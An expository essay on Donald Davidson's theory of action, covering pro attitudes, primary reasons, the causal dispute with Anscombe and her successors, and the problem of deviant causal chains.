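# Davidson's pro attitudes and the attribution of goals to non-human agents

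## What makes an action intentional

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them, and how they explain what they do. Its most influential modern theory comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003). In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson held that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind, believes that this action is of that kind, and acts because of the attitude and belief together. He called the favourable attitude a "pro attitude", which can be anything of this sort that can move a person to act, from a passing urge for a biscuit to a lifelong devotion to honesty.

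### Raising an arm and an arm's going up

A woman's arm may go up because she raises it or because a nurse lifts it while she sleeps, and it can follow the same path in both cases. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. Much of the philosophy of action tries to answer this question.

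The verb "to do" does little to distinguish actions from other behaviour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out, people cough, blush and thrash about in seizures, and in a thin sense they do these things, although they are usually passive throughout. Control seems more promising as a criterion, but it has to be direct. Suppose someone whose left arm is paralysed uses her right arm to push it along a certain path. She intends both movements and guides both from start to finish, but only the movement of the right arm is her action. The movement of the left is an effect of that action, much as a light's coming on is an effect of her pressing a switch. An intention can therefore start and steer a movement without making it an action, and nobody has found it easy to say what "direct" control is.

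Some things an agent does fall short of intentional action. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example, a spider walking across a table controls its legs, and their movements serve to get it from one place to another. A person's fingers may let go of a sweet wrapper in much the same way, without the person noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks this sort of goal-directed activity above mere involuntary behaviour and below intentional action, which is the subject of Davidson's theory. It ranks the fully self-conscious conduct of a reflective person higher still.

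In Davidson's best-known example, a man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. He also alerts a burglar he does not know is there. Davidson, like the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, counted this as one action with four descriptions. Other philosophers count several actions, or identify the action with the whole process from the movement of the man's finger to the alerting of the burglar. If there is only one action, it is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar", so it makes no sense to ask whether it was intentional without specifying a description. For Davidson, an action is something an agent does that is intentional under some description. Alerting the burglar therefore counts as an action, but an ordinary sneeze does not, because it is not intentional under any description.

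The man wanted to turn on the light and knew he was doing so, but he had no wish to alert anybody and did not know about the burglar. According to the teaching notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, it seems almost impossible to explain how the two descriptions differ without mentioning what he wanted and what he knew. This suggests looking for Wittgenstein's remainder in beliefs and desires.

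Davidson noticed a difficulty with the phrase "intentional under a description". A man can intentionally cause himself to trip. What he does to cause the trip is intentional, but the tripping itself is presumably something that happens to him and is not intentional under any description. Yet if he did not trip, it would be false that he intentionally caused himself to trip.

### Belief, desire and consciousness

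Philosophers call beliefs and desires *propositional attitudes*, which are mental states whose content one can state in a that-clause. For example, Maria can believe, fear or be glad that the train is late. The content, "the train is late", is the same in each case, but the attitude differs. English usually expresses wants with an infinitive ("she wants to leave"), but one can rephrase them with a that-clause ("she wants it to be the case that she leaves").

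The sentence "Galileo believed that the earth moves", an example from Lepore and Ludwig's *Davidson*, can be true whether or not the earth moves. Replacing "the earth" with "the third planet from the sun", which refers to the same object, may turn a true report into a false one, since Galileo might not have thought of the earth in that way. The same is true of reports of what people want. The man who alerted the burglar wanted to turn on the light, and on Davidson's count turning on the light and alerting the burglar were the same action, but it does not follow that he wanted to alert the burglar. What a person wants depends on how the person thinks of it, which is presumably why an action can be intentional under one description but not another.

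Belief and desire differ in their *direction of fit*, which is usually illustrated with an example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose the list has "butter" on it, but the man buys margarine. If the detective has written "butter", his record is wrong and he should correct it. The man's mistake was in what he bought, so crossing out "butter" on his list would not put it right. Beliefs are like the detective's record because they are wrong when they fail to match the world. Desires are like the shopping list because a mismatch with the world leaves them unsatisfied but not mistaken.

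Another version of the distinction does not rely on the idea of error. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge normally stops believing it when they open the fridge and see none, whereas someone who wants there to be milk in the fridge goes on wanting it and is now disposed to go to the shop. Davidson did not use this vocabulary in his 1963 paper, but his pair of attitudes has, roughly, one of each sort. Wanting milk would not lead anyone to go to the shop without some belief about where to find it, and that belief alone would not lead them to go either.

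None of this refers to consciousness, a word people use for at least two things. The first is subjective experience. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. (The wording goes back to Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?") The second is knowing what state one is in. For a given state, a person can have either one without the other. A man may feel a hot discomfort whenever a colleague wins a prize and blame indigestion, so that he has the feeling without knowing he is envious. A woman may know that she wants to pay off her mortgage though nothing in her experience at that moment corresponds to the want. Her case does not settle whether a creature with no experience at all could want something, since she has plenty of other experiences.

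### The quarrel over reasons and causes

In 1963 it was not obvious that people's wants and beliefs cause their actions, though it may seem obvious today. According to the chapter *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons for action could not be causes of anything. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling.

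Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that such an explanation made the kneeling intelligible. A. I. Melden, in *Free Action* (1961), discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. An onlooker who has never seen traffic sees only an arm going up. If someone tells her that the driver is signalling and explains the custom, she understands what he is doing and why. She has learned where the movement belongs in a practice with rules, seemingly without hearing about any earlier event that made the arm move.

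Anscombe reached a related position by asking which actions invite the question "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. Suppose a man knocks a cup off a table and, when somebody asks him why, replies that he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He has named a cause, and it is a mental one, but he has given no reason for knocking over the cup and did not do it intentionally. Had he said "to get your attention", he would have given a reason. Anscombe did not deny that actions have causes. Her point was that citing causes, even mental causes, is one thing and giving the reasons for which someone acted is another. (She also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves, a claim with difficulties of its own.)

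The anti-causalists also used what is known as the logical connection argument. David Hume had insisted that a cause and its effect must be distinct existences, with no logical tie between them. The anti-causalists argued that nobody can say what it is to want to raise one's arm without mentioning the raising of one's arm, so the want and the action are logically connected and the want cannot cause the action.

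Davidson came to the dispute somewhat by accident. At Stanford in the 1950s, he had worked on decision theory, the formal study of how preferences and expectations combine in choice. He had also advised a doctoral student, Dan Bennett, who spent a year in England with Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire and came back to write on the philosophy of action. Lepore and Ludwig trace Davidson's change of mind to his reading of Bennett's dissertation, which led him to think that the special features of reason explanations don't prevent them from being causal explanations too. He argued this in a paper that the philosopher Mary Mothersill invited him to give at the American Philosophical Association in 1963. He said that an agent's reasons justify the action, at least minimally and from the agent's own point of view, and also cause it.

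The paper persuaded many philosophers within a few years, and causalism, the view that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a kind of causal explanation, is still the dominant position. It has always had opponents. Some maintain that the intention with which a person acts concerns what the action is *for*, and that no account of the action's causes, however refined, will capture this.

### Where "pro attitude" came from

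The term "pro attitude" predates Davidson's use of it. *Pro-Attitude*, a draft history of the term (Wolfsdorf 2020), traces its first appearance to British moral philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s who were trying to say what "good" means. They had no particular interest in explaining behaviour.

In *The Nature of Goodness*, the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1939) could find no single property that people ascribe to everything they call good, including knives, sunsets, liars and saints. He thought the speaker's favourable attitude unites these uses, but that the word does not *mean* the attitude. Someone who calls an act good expresses a favourable attitude but is talking about the act, just as someone who says "sun" expresses an idea in her mind but is talking about the sun. Ross adds that people also call their own pleasures good, along with the pleasures of others and admirable activities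 such as virtue and the pursuit of knowledge. He says all these seem to share only our "pro-attitude" towards them, a phrase he introduces as one that others had already used. A few years later Broad (1946), in *Some of the Main Problems of Ethics*, described a theory on which a person who makes a moral judgement merely reports an emotion, "pro or anti", towards the thing judged.

Ewing (1948), in *The Definition of Good*, credited the term "pro attitude" to Ross and used it more broadly, defining the good as a fitting object of a pro attitude. He listed choice, desire, liking, pursuit, approval and admiration as examples. He chose a deliberately general term because he thought neither desire nor pursuit was fitting towards every good thing. "Desire", he argued, is ambiguous. If it names a certain uneasy emotion, it is not always fitting, because pining after goods that one can do nothing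 to bring about only makes one miserable. If it means something more than the emotion, it becomes a striving to bring its object about, and it would be franker to say "pursuit". Pursuit is not always fitting either. A noble act of self-sacrifice deserves admiration, but it would be perverse to go about sacrificing oneself for the sake of it when it does nobody any good.

Davidson also wanted a word wider than "desire", for a different reason. People act from urges and cravings, but they also act from moral principle, taste, economic prejudice or respect for convention, or because they have promised. A man who spends Saturday helping a neighbour move house because he said he would may truthfully insist that he does not want to. One can reply that he must want to in *some* sense, since he is doing it, but then "want" no longer has its everyday meaning. "Pro attitude" has the advantage of not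 sounding like an everyday word. Davidson still often wrote "want" or "desire", usually in the wide sense.

Ewing used "pro-attitude" for whatever response a good thing merits, while Davidson later used it for whatever inclines a person towards doing something. These may not be the same states, since one can admire a dead general's courage without being moved to do anything about it. Wolfsdorf goes further and argues that the term is ambiguous between states like wanting and states like liking. This criticism seems fair to Ewing, whose list includes both pursuit and admiration. It applies less clearly to Davidson, who cared about the attitudes for their part in producing action, although the moral and aesthetic views he included do look more like evaluations than drives.

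Three questions remain about pro attitudes in Davidson's sense. What does a pro attitude do when somebody acts, and is Davidson right that it helps to cause the action? Must its owner be conscious of it, either by feeling it or by knowing that it is there? Who or what can have one? People say that dogs, companies and computer programs want things, and they may mean it literally or may only be using a convenient way to predict what these will do.

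## The pro attitude and the belief that make up a reason

"Actions, Reasons, and Causes" is about explanations of an action that cite the person's own reason for it. Davidson opens the paper by asking how such a reason is related to the action. He calls an explanation of this kind a *rationalization*, without the word's current suggestion of an excuse made up afterwards. If a woman says she took an umbrella because it looked like rain, and that really was why she took it, her explanation is a rationalization. Davidson reprinted the paper almost unchanged in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), and in the introduction he notes several points on which he had changed his mind.

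### What a primary reason consists of

Saying that an action appealed to someone does not explain why she did it. We also need to know what about it appealed to her. She may have found it pleasant or thought it her duty, but there must be some feature or consequence of the action that she favoured, and she must have believed that the action had it. This is why acting for a reason takes both a pro attitude and a belief, and Davidson calls the pair the *primary reason* for the action. (He uses "believes" loosely enough to take in knowing, perceiving, noticing and remembering.)

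Davidson's pro attitudes include desires, wantings, urges and promptings, but also moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices, social conventions, and public and private goals and values. They range from lifelong attitudes, such as a love of children or a taste for loud company, to momentary ones, such as a sudden desire to touch somebody's elbow. Davidson counts a social convention only in so far as we can interpret it as an agent's attitude toward actions of a certain kind, because a convention is not itself anybody's state of mind. For example, the custom of tipping waiters does not by itself move anyone to leave a tip. A diner who leaves one has to favour doing what is customary, or favour something else about tipping.

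One of Davidson's examples is a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint. Even when he finally gives in, he need not believe that drinking paint is worth doing. He still drinks it intentionally, and his primary reason consists of his yen to drink paint and his belief that he is drinking paint. If a pro attitude had to be a judgment that some kind of action is worth doing, he would have no primary reason, and it would be hard to say why his drinking the paint was intentional.

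Davidson thinks that every rationalization justifies the action, but only in the "somewhat anaemic" sense that, when the agent acted, there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view. One can set this out as a *practical syllogism*, an argument that ends in a conclusion about an action. For example, any act of mine that is drinking paint has something desirable about it, this act is drinking paint, and so this act has something desirable about it. The conclusion is compatible with there being many excellent reasons not to drink the paint. Anscombe, following Aristotle, drew the stronger conclusion that the action is desirable, because she thought of the syllogism as reasoning about what to do. Davidson thought that such reasoning involves weighing reasons against each other, and he used the syllogism only to analyse what it is to act for a reason.

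The paint drinker might not accept even the weak conclusion. He might see nothing good about drinking paint and just feel an urge to do it. Whether someone can want something without seeing any good in it depends on one's theory of desire. Davidson dropped the deductive link between reasons and actions a few years later, when trying to explain why people act against their better judgment.

He states his account of primary reasons more carefully in a condition that he labels C1. Something is a primary reason why an agent performed action A under description d only if it consists of a pro attitude of the agent's toward actions that have some property, together with the agent's belief that A, under description d, has it. Later in the paper he adds C2, which reads "A primary reason for an action is its cause." If S is the agent and F is the property, the two conditions come to this:

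- **C1:** S has a pro attitude toward actions that are F, and S believes that A, under the description d, is F.
- **C2:** S's pro attitude and belief cause A.

In one of Davidson's examples, a sailor eases the jib (lets out the small sail at the front) because she thinks this will stop the mainsail from backing (catching the wind on the wrong side). Here d is "easing the jib" and F is the property of stopping the mainsail from backing. She mentions only the belief, since her listener can assume that she wants to stop the mainsail from backing. A man who says he is biting his thumb at you because he wants to insult you mentions only the pro attitude. Everyday explanations usually leave out one of the two.

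Some explanations mention neither the pro attitude nor the belief. We say that a man left a cocktail party from claustrophobia, or that a woman poisoned her rival out of jealousy. Davidson thinks these explanations work because we know roughly what claustrophobic and jealous people want. Jealous people tend to want to harm their rivals, for example, and the poisoner believes that her action will do this. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had analysed "he boasted from vanity" as attributing to the man a general tendency to do whatever he thinks will win him admiration and envy whenever he gets the chance. Critics objected that somebody might boast from vanity just once. Davidson replies that, whether or not the boaster has this tendency, he must have wanted admiration and envy and believed that boasting would produce them, and that this want and belief make up a primary reason.

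Knowing someone's primary reason tells us an intention with which they acted, but knowing the intention does not fully tell us the reason. If James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, he has some pro attitude toward pleasing her, but we don't know whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks he has a duty to. In 1963 Davidson held that the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" does not name a state, an event, or anything else, and merely lets us describe his going to church more fully. He later rejected this view and held that intending is a state in its own right.

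### Wanting to do something and wanting something to be the case

C1 is about attitudes toward *kinds* of action because a want does not single out one particular action. Suppose you want to turn on the light and then turn it on. You did so at a precise moment and with a particular movement of your finger, but you did not want that exact moment or movement, and countless other actions would have satisfied you. You could also have had the same want and never acted on it, in which case there would have been no event of turning on the light for you to have wanted. Ferrero observes in *Intention* that the particular action comes into a primary reason only through the belief.

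Later writers more often speak of desires for *states of affairs*. They would say that you want the light to be on and believe that flipping the switch will turn it on. In *Davidson on events*, Corfield asks whether to read Davidson's scheme this way, as a pro attitude toward a state and a belief that some activity will bring it about.

In Davidson's terms, a desire for a state of affairs, "S desires that p", becomes "S has a pro attitude toward actions that bring it about that p". The matching belief is that an action A, under the description d, will bring it about that p. In the other direction, "S has a pro attitude toward actions that are F" becomes "S desires that S do something that is F".

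In many cases the choice makes little difference. Davidson's gardener pulls weeds because he wants a beautiful lawn. A beautiful lawn is not an action, so strictly speaking the gardener hasn't given his primary reason. To give it, he would have to say that he sees something desirable in any action with a good chance of making the lawn beautiful, and Davidson says it would be fatuous to add this. Davidson does not think we need to suppose that the gardener first wants the lawn and then, in a further step, wants to weed. But he insists that wanting the lawn explains the weeding only if the gardener also wants to do what he believes will produce a beautiful lawn.

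In other cases, saying what state of affairs an agent wants doesn't specify what kind of action he favours. "I want that gold watch in the window" explains why someone walked into a shop, but only because it suggests that he wanted to buy the watch. He might have wanted to steal it. Either way, he wants to have the watch, but the kinds of action he favours are different.

People also want things they can do nothing about. A woman may want her late grandfather to have had a happy childhood. The translation gives her a pro attitude toward actions that would bring this about, though she knows there are none, and this seems a poor description of what she feels. A man may want his rich uncle to die soon, which translates into a pro attitude toward actions that would bring about his death. Davidson could say that the man has this attitude but that it is weak, or that his horror of murder outweighs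 it, since pro attitudes, as the can of paint example shows, need not be verdicts about what to do. But it seems possible that the man finds nothing attractive in killing his uncle and would merely welcome the news.

Translating in the other direction is safer, provided that the content of the desire still includes the agent. The man who has promised to help his neighbour move house doesn't keep his word if a removal firm does the job, even though the neighbour has moved. He favours *his* helping, so the desire has to be that he himself help.

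The difference matters for goals, because people usually describe a goal as an outcome. To have a reason to act, in Davidson's sense, someone who favours an outcome must also favour actions that lead to it and believe that some particular action is one of them.

### The switch and the prowler

We can apply C1 to the man who comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler. Suppose he wants to turn on the light, so that F is the property of being a turning on of the light.

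He believes that his action, described as flipping the switch, will turn on the light. That gives him a primary reason for the action under that description, and he flips the switch intentionally. He also turns on the light intentionally, since that is what he wanted to do. Ferrero notes that Davidson never quite states the rule that an action is intentional under the description the agent wanted it to satisfy. But Davidson seems to rely on it, at least for actions that succeed, because he says that giving "I wanted to turn on the light" as one's reason for turning it on implies that one did so intentionally.

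It is less clear whether the man illuminated the room intentionally. Davidson says that wanting to turn on the light does not rationalize illuminating the room. If the man turned on the light in order to see, then he also had a pro attitude toward illuminating the room, and he illuminated it intentionally. But he could have turned on the light without having that pro attitude. Ferrero imagines an electrician who flips the switch only to check that the circuit works. A tiny indicator light would have served her just as well, but someone has fitted a strong bulb, and she knows that the room will light up. She has the belief that would be part of a primary reason for illuminating the room but lacks the pro attitude. On C1, then, she has no primary reason for illuminating it, so it is natural to say that she doesn't do so intentionally. Yet her case seems quite different from that of the man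 and the prowler, since she knew what would happen. C1 does not capture this difference, but one could do so by saying that she illuminates the room knowingly but not intentionally, although some would deny that a person can do something knowingly without doing it intentionally.

Nothing in the man's primary reason concerns the prowler, so he alerted the prowler unintentionally. This is why C1 needs the phrase "under the description d". Without it, if flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, the man's reason for flipping the switch would also be his reason for alerting the prowler. It would follow that he alerted the prowler because he wanted to turn on the light, which is false.

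Failed actions also raise a problem. If the bulb has burnt out, the man intentionally flips the switch but doesn't turn on the light, and one cannot intentionally do what one does not do. If the switch is stuck, he doesn't even flip it. It still seems that he did *something* intentionally, and Ferrero suggests that this was moving his finger. But moving his finger does not appear in the primary reason we would naturally assign to him under C1, so Ferrero proposes that a primary reason should include or entail some reference to the bodily movement with which the agent acts.

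### The argument from "because"

C1 does not mention causes, and many of Davidson's opponents could have accepted it. His main argument for C2 begins with the sentence "He exercised and he wanted to reduce and thought exercise would do it", where "reduce" means lose weight. All three parts may be true even if the man exercised only because his friends were going to the gym. In that case, he had a reason to exercise but did not exercise for that reason. To explain why he exercised, we have to replace the first "and" with "because" and say what "because" adds. Davidson answers that it adds causation. The explanation is true only if the man's desire to lose weight and his belief about exercise caused him to exercise.

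The case of Melden's driver, who raises his arm to signal a turn, works in the same way. Davidson asks us to list the circumstances that are supposed to make the movement intelligible. The driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal, and knows that raising his arm is how to do it. When he raises his arm, he might still be waving to a friend. The circumstances show that he had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason. If we say that he raised it *in order to* signal, we explain the movement, but only by assuming the relation we were trying to understand.

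Davidson accepts that when we learn someone's reason for an action, we redescribe the action and see where it fits into a larger pattern, but he denies that this rules out causes. When we say that an injured person was burned, we redescribe the injury in terms of its cause. Relating an event to its cause also fits it into a pattern, one we understand as well as any.

It is unclear what C2 means, because beliefs and desires are states, and Davidson thinks a state can cause something only if an event sets it off. A structural defect may cause a bridge to collapse, but presumably something happened to make it collapse when it did. For actions, he suggests that the event is often the onset of an attitude, as when someone sees a melon and starts wanting to eat it. The driver signalled when he noticed that his turn was coming up. Sometimes we can't say what the event was, but Davidson thinks we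 can still be sure there was one, as we are with many bridge collapses. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, therefore reads C2 as a claim about causal *explanation*. On this reading, a pro attitude explains an action much as a sugar cube's solubility explains why it dissolved in coffee, and citing the attitude commits us to the claim that some event connected with it caused the action.

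This argument for C2 is an inference to the best explanation. Davidson acknowledges this when he presents his scheme as the best available "failing a satisfactory alternative". I think most of his critics would agree that he shows beyond reasonable doubt that C1 leaves something out. Whether the missing element has to be a cause depends on what other explanations there are.

### Answers that do without causes

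Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, agrees that we need to explain what actually happened, not just show how the action could have seemed sensible to the agent. But she thinks Davidson's pair of attitudes does not explain this properly. In her example, Erin leaves a room because she mistakenly thinks a meeting is over. If you asked Erin what counted in favour of leaving, she would cite the end of the meeting, not her belief that it had ended. Since the meeting has not ended, its end can't explain her departure, so we have to cite something about Erin instead. Davidson cites her belief, along with some pro attitude. Hieronymi objects that a belief and a desire might cause someone to move even if that person never treated what those attitudes are about as a reason.

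She proposes a different explanation, in which Erin faced the question of whether to leave and took the fact that the meeting was over to settle it. In doing so, Erin came to intend to leave, and she then carried out that intention. This account identifies which consideration Erin acted on and what part it played, but leaves open whether the explanation is causal.

Hieronymi's account also leaves much of the original puzzle unsolved. Suppose that Erin was also bored, which gave her another reason to leave. The account does not explain what makes it true that she took the end of the meeting, rather than her boredom, to settle the question of whether to leave. Nor does it explain how carrying out an intention differs from having one and then happening to move. Hieronymi acknowledges these gaps and says that a causal theory might fill them. Her account does not show that C2 is false, but it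 does constrain C2, because any causal story must include the agent's treating something as a reason.

Maria Alvarez attacks the view more directly in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013). She separates the claim that explanations by reasons are causal from the claim that reasons are mental states that cause actions. She rejects the second and leaves the first open. Suppose she waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. Her reason is a fact about water. She has to be aware of this fact to act on it, but her awareness is not her reason. We can also explain her action by citing her belief about evaporation. But then, she argues, we are citing the *fact that she believes it*, and that fact is not itself a mental state, just as the fact that someone is rich is not a sum of money.

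A causalist might give up the claim that reasons are mental states and say only that mental states closely related to our reasons cause our actions. Alvarez thinks this fails too, at least for causalists who identify mental states with brain states. She grants that brain states cause a person's arm to rise. But she argues that raising one's arm is causing it to rise, and that causing an event cannot be the same as the event caused. So the brain states cause the arm's rising, which is the result of the action, not the action itself. Davidson would reject this distinction, because he held that my raising my arm and its rising are the same event.

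I think Alvarez's argument about facts is a bigger problem for Davidson's wording than for his central idea. C2, as he wrote it, says that a primary reason is a cause. If a primary reason is a fact, we could restate C2 as the claim that the agent acted as she did because she had a certain pro attitude and belief, where "because" is causal. This is close to how Kietzmann reads C2, and it is all that the argument from "because" was supposed to establish.

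Other philosophers explain the "because" differently. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, discusses Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. C1 is true of both reasons. According to Davidson, she acted for the first reason because it caused her trip and the second did not. Carl Ginet appeals to the intention that accompanies the trip. If Amelie intends to meet Carol by travelling, that is her reason, whether or not the intention caused anything. George Wilson and Scott Sehon say that the trip had the purpose of meeting Carol, and that facts about purposes do not reduce to facts about causes. Kietzmann finds two further answers in Anscombe and the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright. On the first, the reason someone acts for is the one that figures in her own knowledge of what she is doing. On the second, it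 is the one that best fits her character, her history and her view of herself. The first answer depends heavily on how well people know their reasons.

C2 is also insufficient by itself. The obvious explanation for why Amelie's wish to see Carol caused the trip, while her wish to see Steve did not, is that the first wish was stronger. But as *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* points out, people who deny that reasons are causes can also say that some reasons move us more strongly than others. Which side has the better theory would then depend on which has the better account of motivational strength.

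Capraru thinks that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have answered Davidson, but he offers a new argument that reasons are causes. People very often do what they have reason to do, which is to be expected if reasons cause actions but looks like an enormous coincidence if they do not. Wilson replies that it is simply a fundamental fact about agents that they would not even try to do something if they had no objective in view. That seems to me to restate what needed explaining. Still, Capraru's argument only gives us grounds for thinking that reasons generally cause actions. It does not show, as Davidson wanted, that being the cause is what makes a reason the one Amelie acted on.

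### Logical connections and missing laws

Davidson also had to answer arguments that reasons cannot be causes. One was that wanting to raise one's arm is logically connected to raising it, and so cannot cause it.

Davidson replies to that argument by distinguishing events from descriptions of them. Suppose that A caused B. We can then describe A as "the cause of B" and say that the cause of B caused B. That sentence is trivial, but A still caused B. Whether a causal statement is true depends on which events it is about, so it can be true even when the words we use for those events are logically connected.

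The supposed connection between wanting and acting is not very tight. There is no logical link between "I flipped the switch" and "I wanted to turn on the light". "I turned on the light" seems closer to "I wanted to turn on the light", but neither sentence implies the other, and Davidson says the link is grammatical.

He then argues that we would learn something from hearing about the want even if wanting to turn on the light simply *meant* being disposed to do anything one believed would turn it on. The want and the belief together would then imply the action, just as "it is water-soluble and someone put it in water" implies "it dissolved". But the fact that a thing dissolved when someone put it in water doesn't imply that it is soluble, so mentioning its solubility adds information. In fact, wants are not mere dispositions to perform the actions they explain, because we also recognise them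 by how people feel and by other things people do.

The demand for laws comes from Hume, who held that things of the same kind as a cause are always followed by things of the same kind as its effect. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré accepted this for ordinary causes and concluded that reasons are different. Saying that a man handed over his wallet because someone threatened him does not imply that he would do the same again in the same circumstances.

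Davidson thinks it is hopeless for psychologists to try to refine rough laws about how people respond to threats into laws that predict decisions. What looks afterwards like *the* reason for an action was often one of many considerations for the person deciding. To predict the decision, we would need to know how strongly each consideration counted, and we cannot learn that by refining generalizations like "people who want X tend to do Y".

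He argues instead that one can know what caused something without knowing a law. I may see a rock break a window and be certain that it did, though I have no law that says which blows will break which windows. Hume's claim that causal statements imply laws could mean that "A caused B" implies some particular law stated in the same terms. Or it could mean only that there is *some* law covering the two events, under some description of each. Davidson accepts the weaker version, which one can state roughly as follows:

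"A caused B" is true if and only if there are descriptions a of A and b of B such that "a caused b" follows from a true causal law.

Suppose a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. Davidson says it is only slightly less ridiculous to look for a law about hurricanes and catastrophes, because an exact law would use quite different terms. Likewise, if a man's wanting to lose weight caused him to exercise, some law must cover the case, but it may be stated only in terms of neurons or chemicals, not wanting or exercise.

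This answers the objection, but it creates a difficulty for Davidson's position. He brought in causation to explain how a person's reason makes a difference to what the person does. On his view of laws, however, the law that links the two events need not refer to reasons at all. As Ferrero puts it, reasons are not causes in virtue of the features that make them justify. The man's wish to lose weight caused him to exercise, but this leaves open whether it did so *because* it was a wish to lose weight. Kietzmann adds that we have no independent evidence that there is always a suitable event behind an explanation by reasons. We believe there is only because we accept C2 and Davidson's account of causal explanation.

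### Necessary conditions

Davidson did not offer C1 and C2 as a definition of acting for a reason. He stated C1 with "only if", and when he added C2, he warned in a footnote that the two together may not be sufficient. In 1963 he still hoped to define an intentional action as one that someone does for a reason. He argued that this would cover even a person who claims to be whistling "for no reason", since the person usually means that there is no reason besides wanting to whistle. In the 1963 wording of the footnote, he also anticipated conditions that would be sufficient as well as necessary. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he concluded that nobody could supply them, at least without using the notion of intention itself, because a primary reason can cause exactly the movement it is a reason for and the movement can still be unintentional.

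## Why a matching cause is not enough

Davidson's "Freedom to Act" describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The climber's want and belief satisfy both C1 and C2, but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally.

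Adding that the climber must also have come to want to loosen his grip doesn't help. Davidson points out that we would then have to ask how this second want arose and how it caused the loosening. It might have unnerved him just as the first one did.

### Inside the agent and out in the world

Philosophers call these cases *wayward* or *deviant causal chains*. The climber's chain goes wrong inside him, between his attitudes and his hands. A chain can also go wrong outside the agent. In an example Davidson takes from Dan Bennett, a man tries to kill someone by shooting him. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted the victim dead and believed that shooting would cause his death, and it did.

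The gunman pulled the trigger intentionally, and the only doubt is whether he intentionally killed anyone. The climber did not even loosen his grip intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains the difference in terms of *basic actions*, which are roughly the things a person can do without doing something else, such as raising a hand, but not signalling by raising it. Waywardness in the world affects non-basic actions like killing someone with a gun, whereas waywardness inside the agent means the agent did not perform even a basic action.

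Davidson also mentions a more ordinary way for a primary reason to fail. A man might want to catch the last post and believe that leaving now is the best way to catch it, but never put the two together, much as people can believe the premises of an argument without drawing the conclusion. This suggests that the climber lacks some practical reasoning to connect his attitudes with his movement.

### A plan, or a guiding hand

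The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed a repair that requires the wanted effect to come about by a route that at least roughly matches the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would send a bullet into his victim, and his reasoning did not include the pigs. Philosophers also express this condition by saying that the effect must come about according to the agent's plan. The condition also gives the right answer about Roderick Chisholm's example of a nephew who sets out to kill his uncle for the inheritance and, on the way to the uncle's house, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle.

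One difficulty is how closely the events have to match the plan. If the bullet hits the victim's neck instead of his chest, the gunman has still killed him intentionally. If the bullet misses, bounces off a lamp post and then hits him, people may well disagree about whether the killing was intentional. But the word "intentionally" is vague, so it may not matter if the matching condition is equally vague.

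A more serious worry is that a plan to kill someone by shooting him looks very like an intention to do so. A causalist could reply that a plan is just a want plus some beliefs about what will lead to what. But suppose the gunman had noticed the pigs and thought they might stampede towards his victim, though he was relying on his aim. He would then have believed that a stampede might happen, but it would not have been part of his plan. It is hard to say why not, except that he did not intend to kill the man that way.

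In any case, the condition helps only once the agent has done something intentionally. It connects the gunman's pulling the trigger with the death, and assumes that he pulled it intentionally. It doesn't rule out the climber's case, because everything after his grip loosens might go exactly as he would have planned. Davidson was unsure whether anyone could solve the problem about the pigs, but he thought the problem about the climber was insurmountable.

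The usual fix for basic actions is to require *continued guidance*, meaning that the attitudes must keep guiding the movement after they start it. The teaching notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* present this requirement alongside causation according to a plan. A woman putting down a very full cup slows her hand as the coffee nears the rim, and if somebody bumps her elbow, she corrects for it. The climber's fingers just slip, and might have kept slipping even if he had changed his mind halfway.

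Whether this avoids the notion of intentional action depends on who or what does the guiding. If the *climber* has to guide his fingers, we have brought in a person's control over his own movements, which is more or less what we wanted to explain. If his attitudes do it, we can describe the guidance as feedback. The movement departs from what he wants, he perceives this, and the perception and the want together cause a correction. A thermostat does something similar for the temperature of a room, so there is nothing circular about this. (Snapping one's fingers is over too quickly for any correction, so the requirement had better be that the attitudes *would* correct the movement if there were time.)

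But corrections have causes too, and these can also be wayward. Suppose that whenever the climber notices his grip tightening, the thought of being stuck with the weight makes him panic again, and his fingers loosen. His grip now responds from moment to moment to what he wants and perceives, yet he still doesn't seem to be letting go intentionally. We could insist that panic is the wrong kind of responsiveness, but then we need to say what the right kind is. Many philosophers have proposed more elaborate conditions, but none has won general acceptance.

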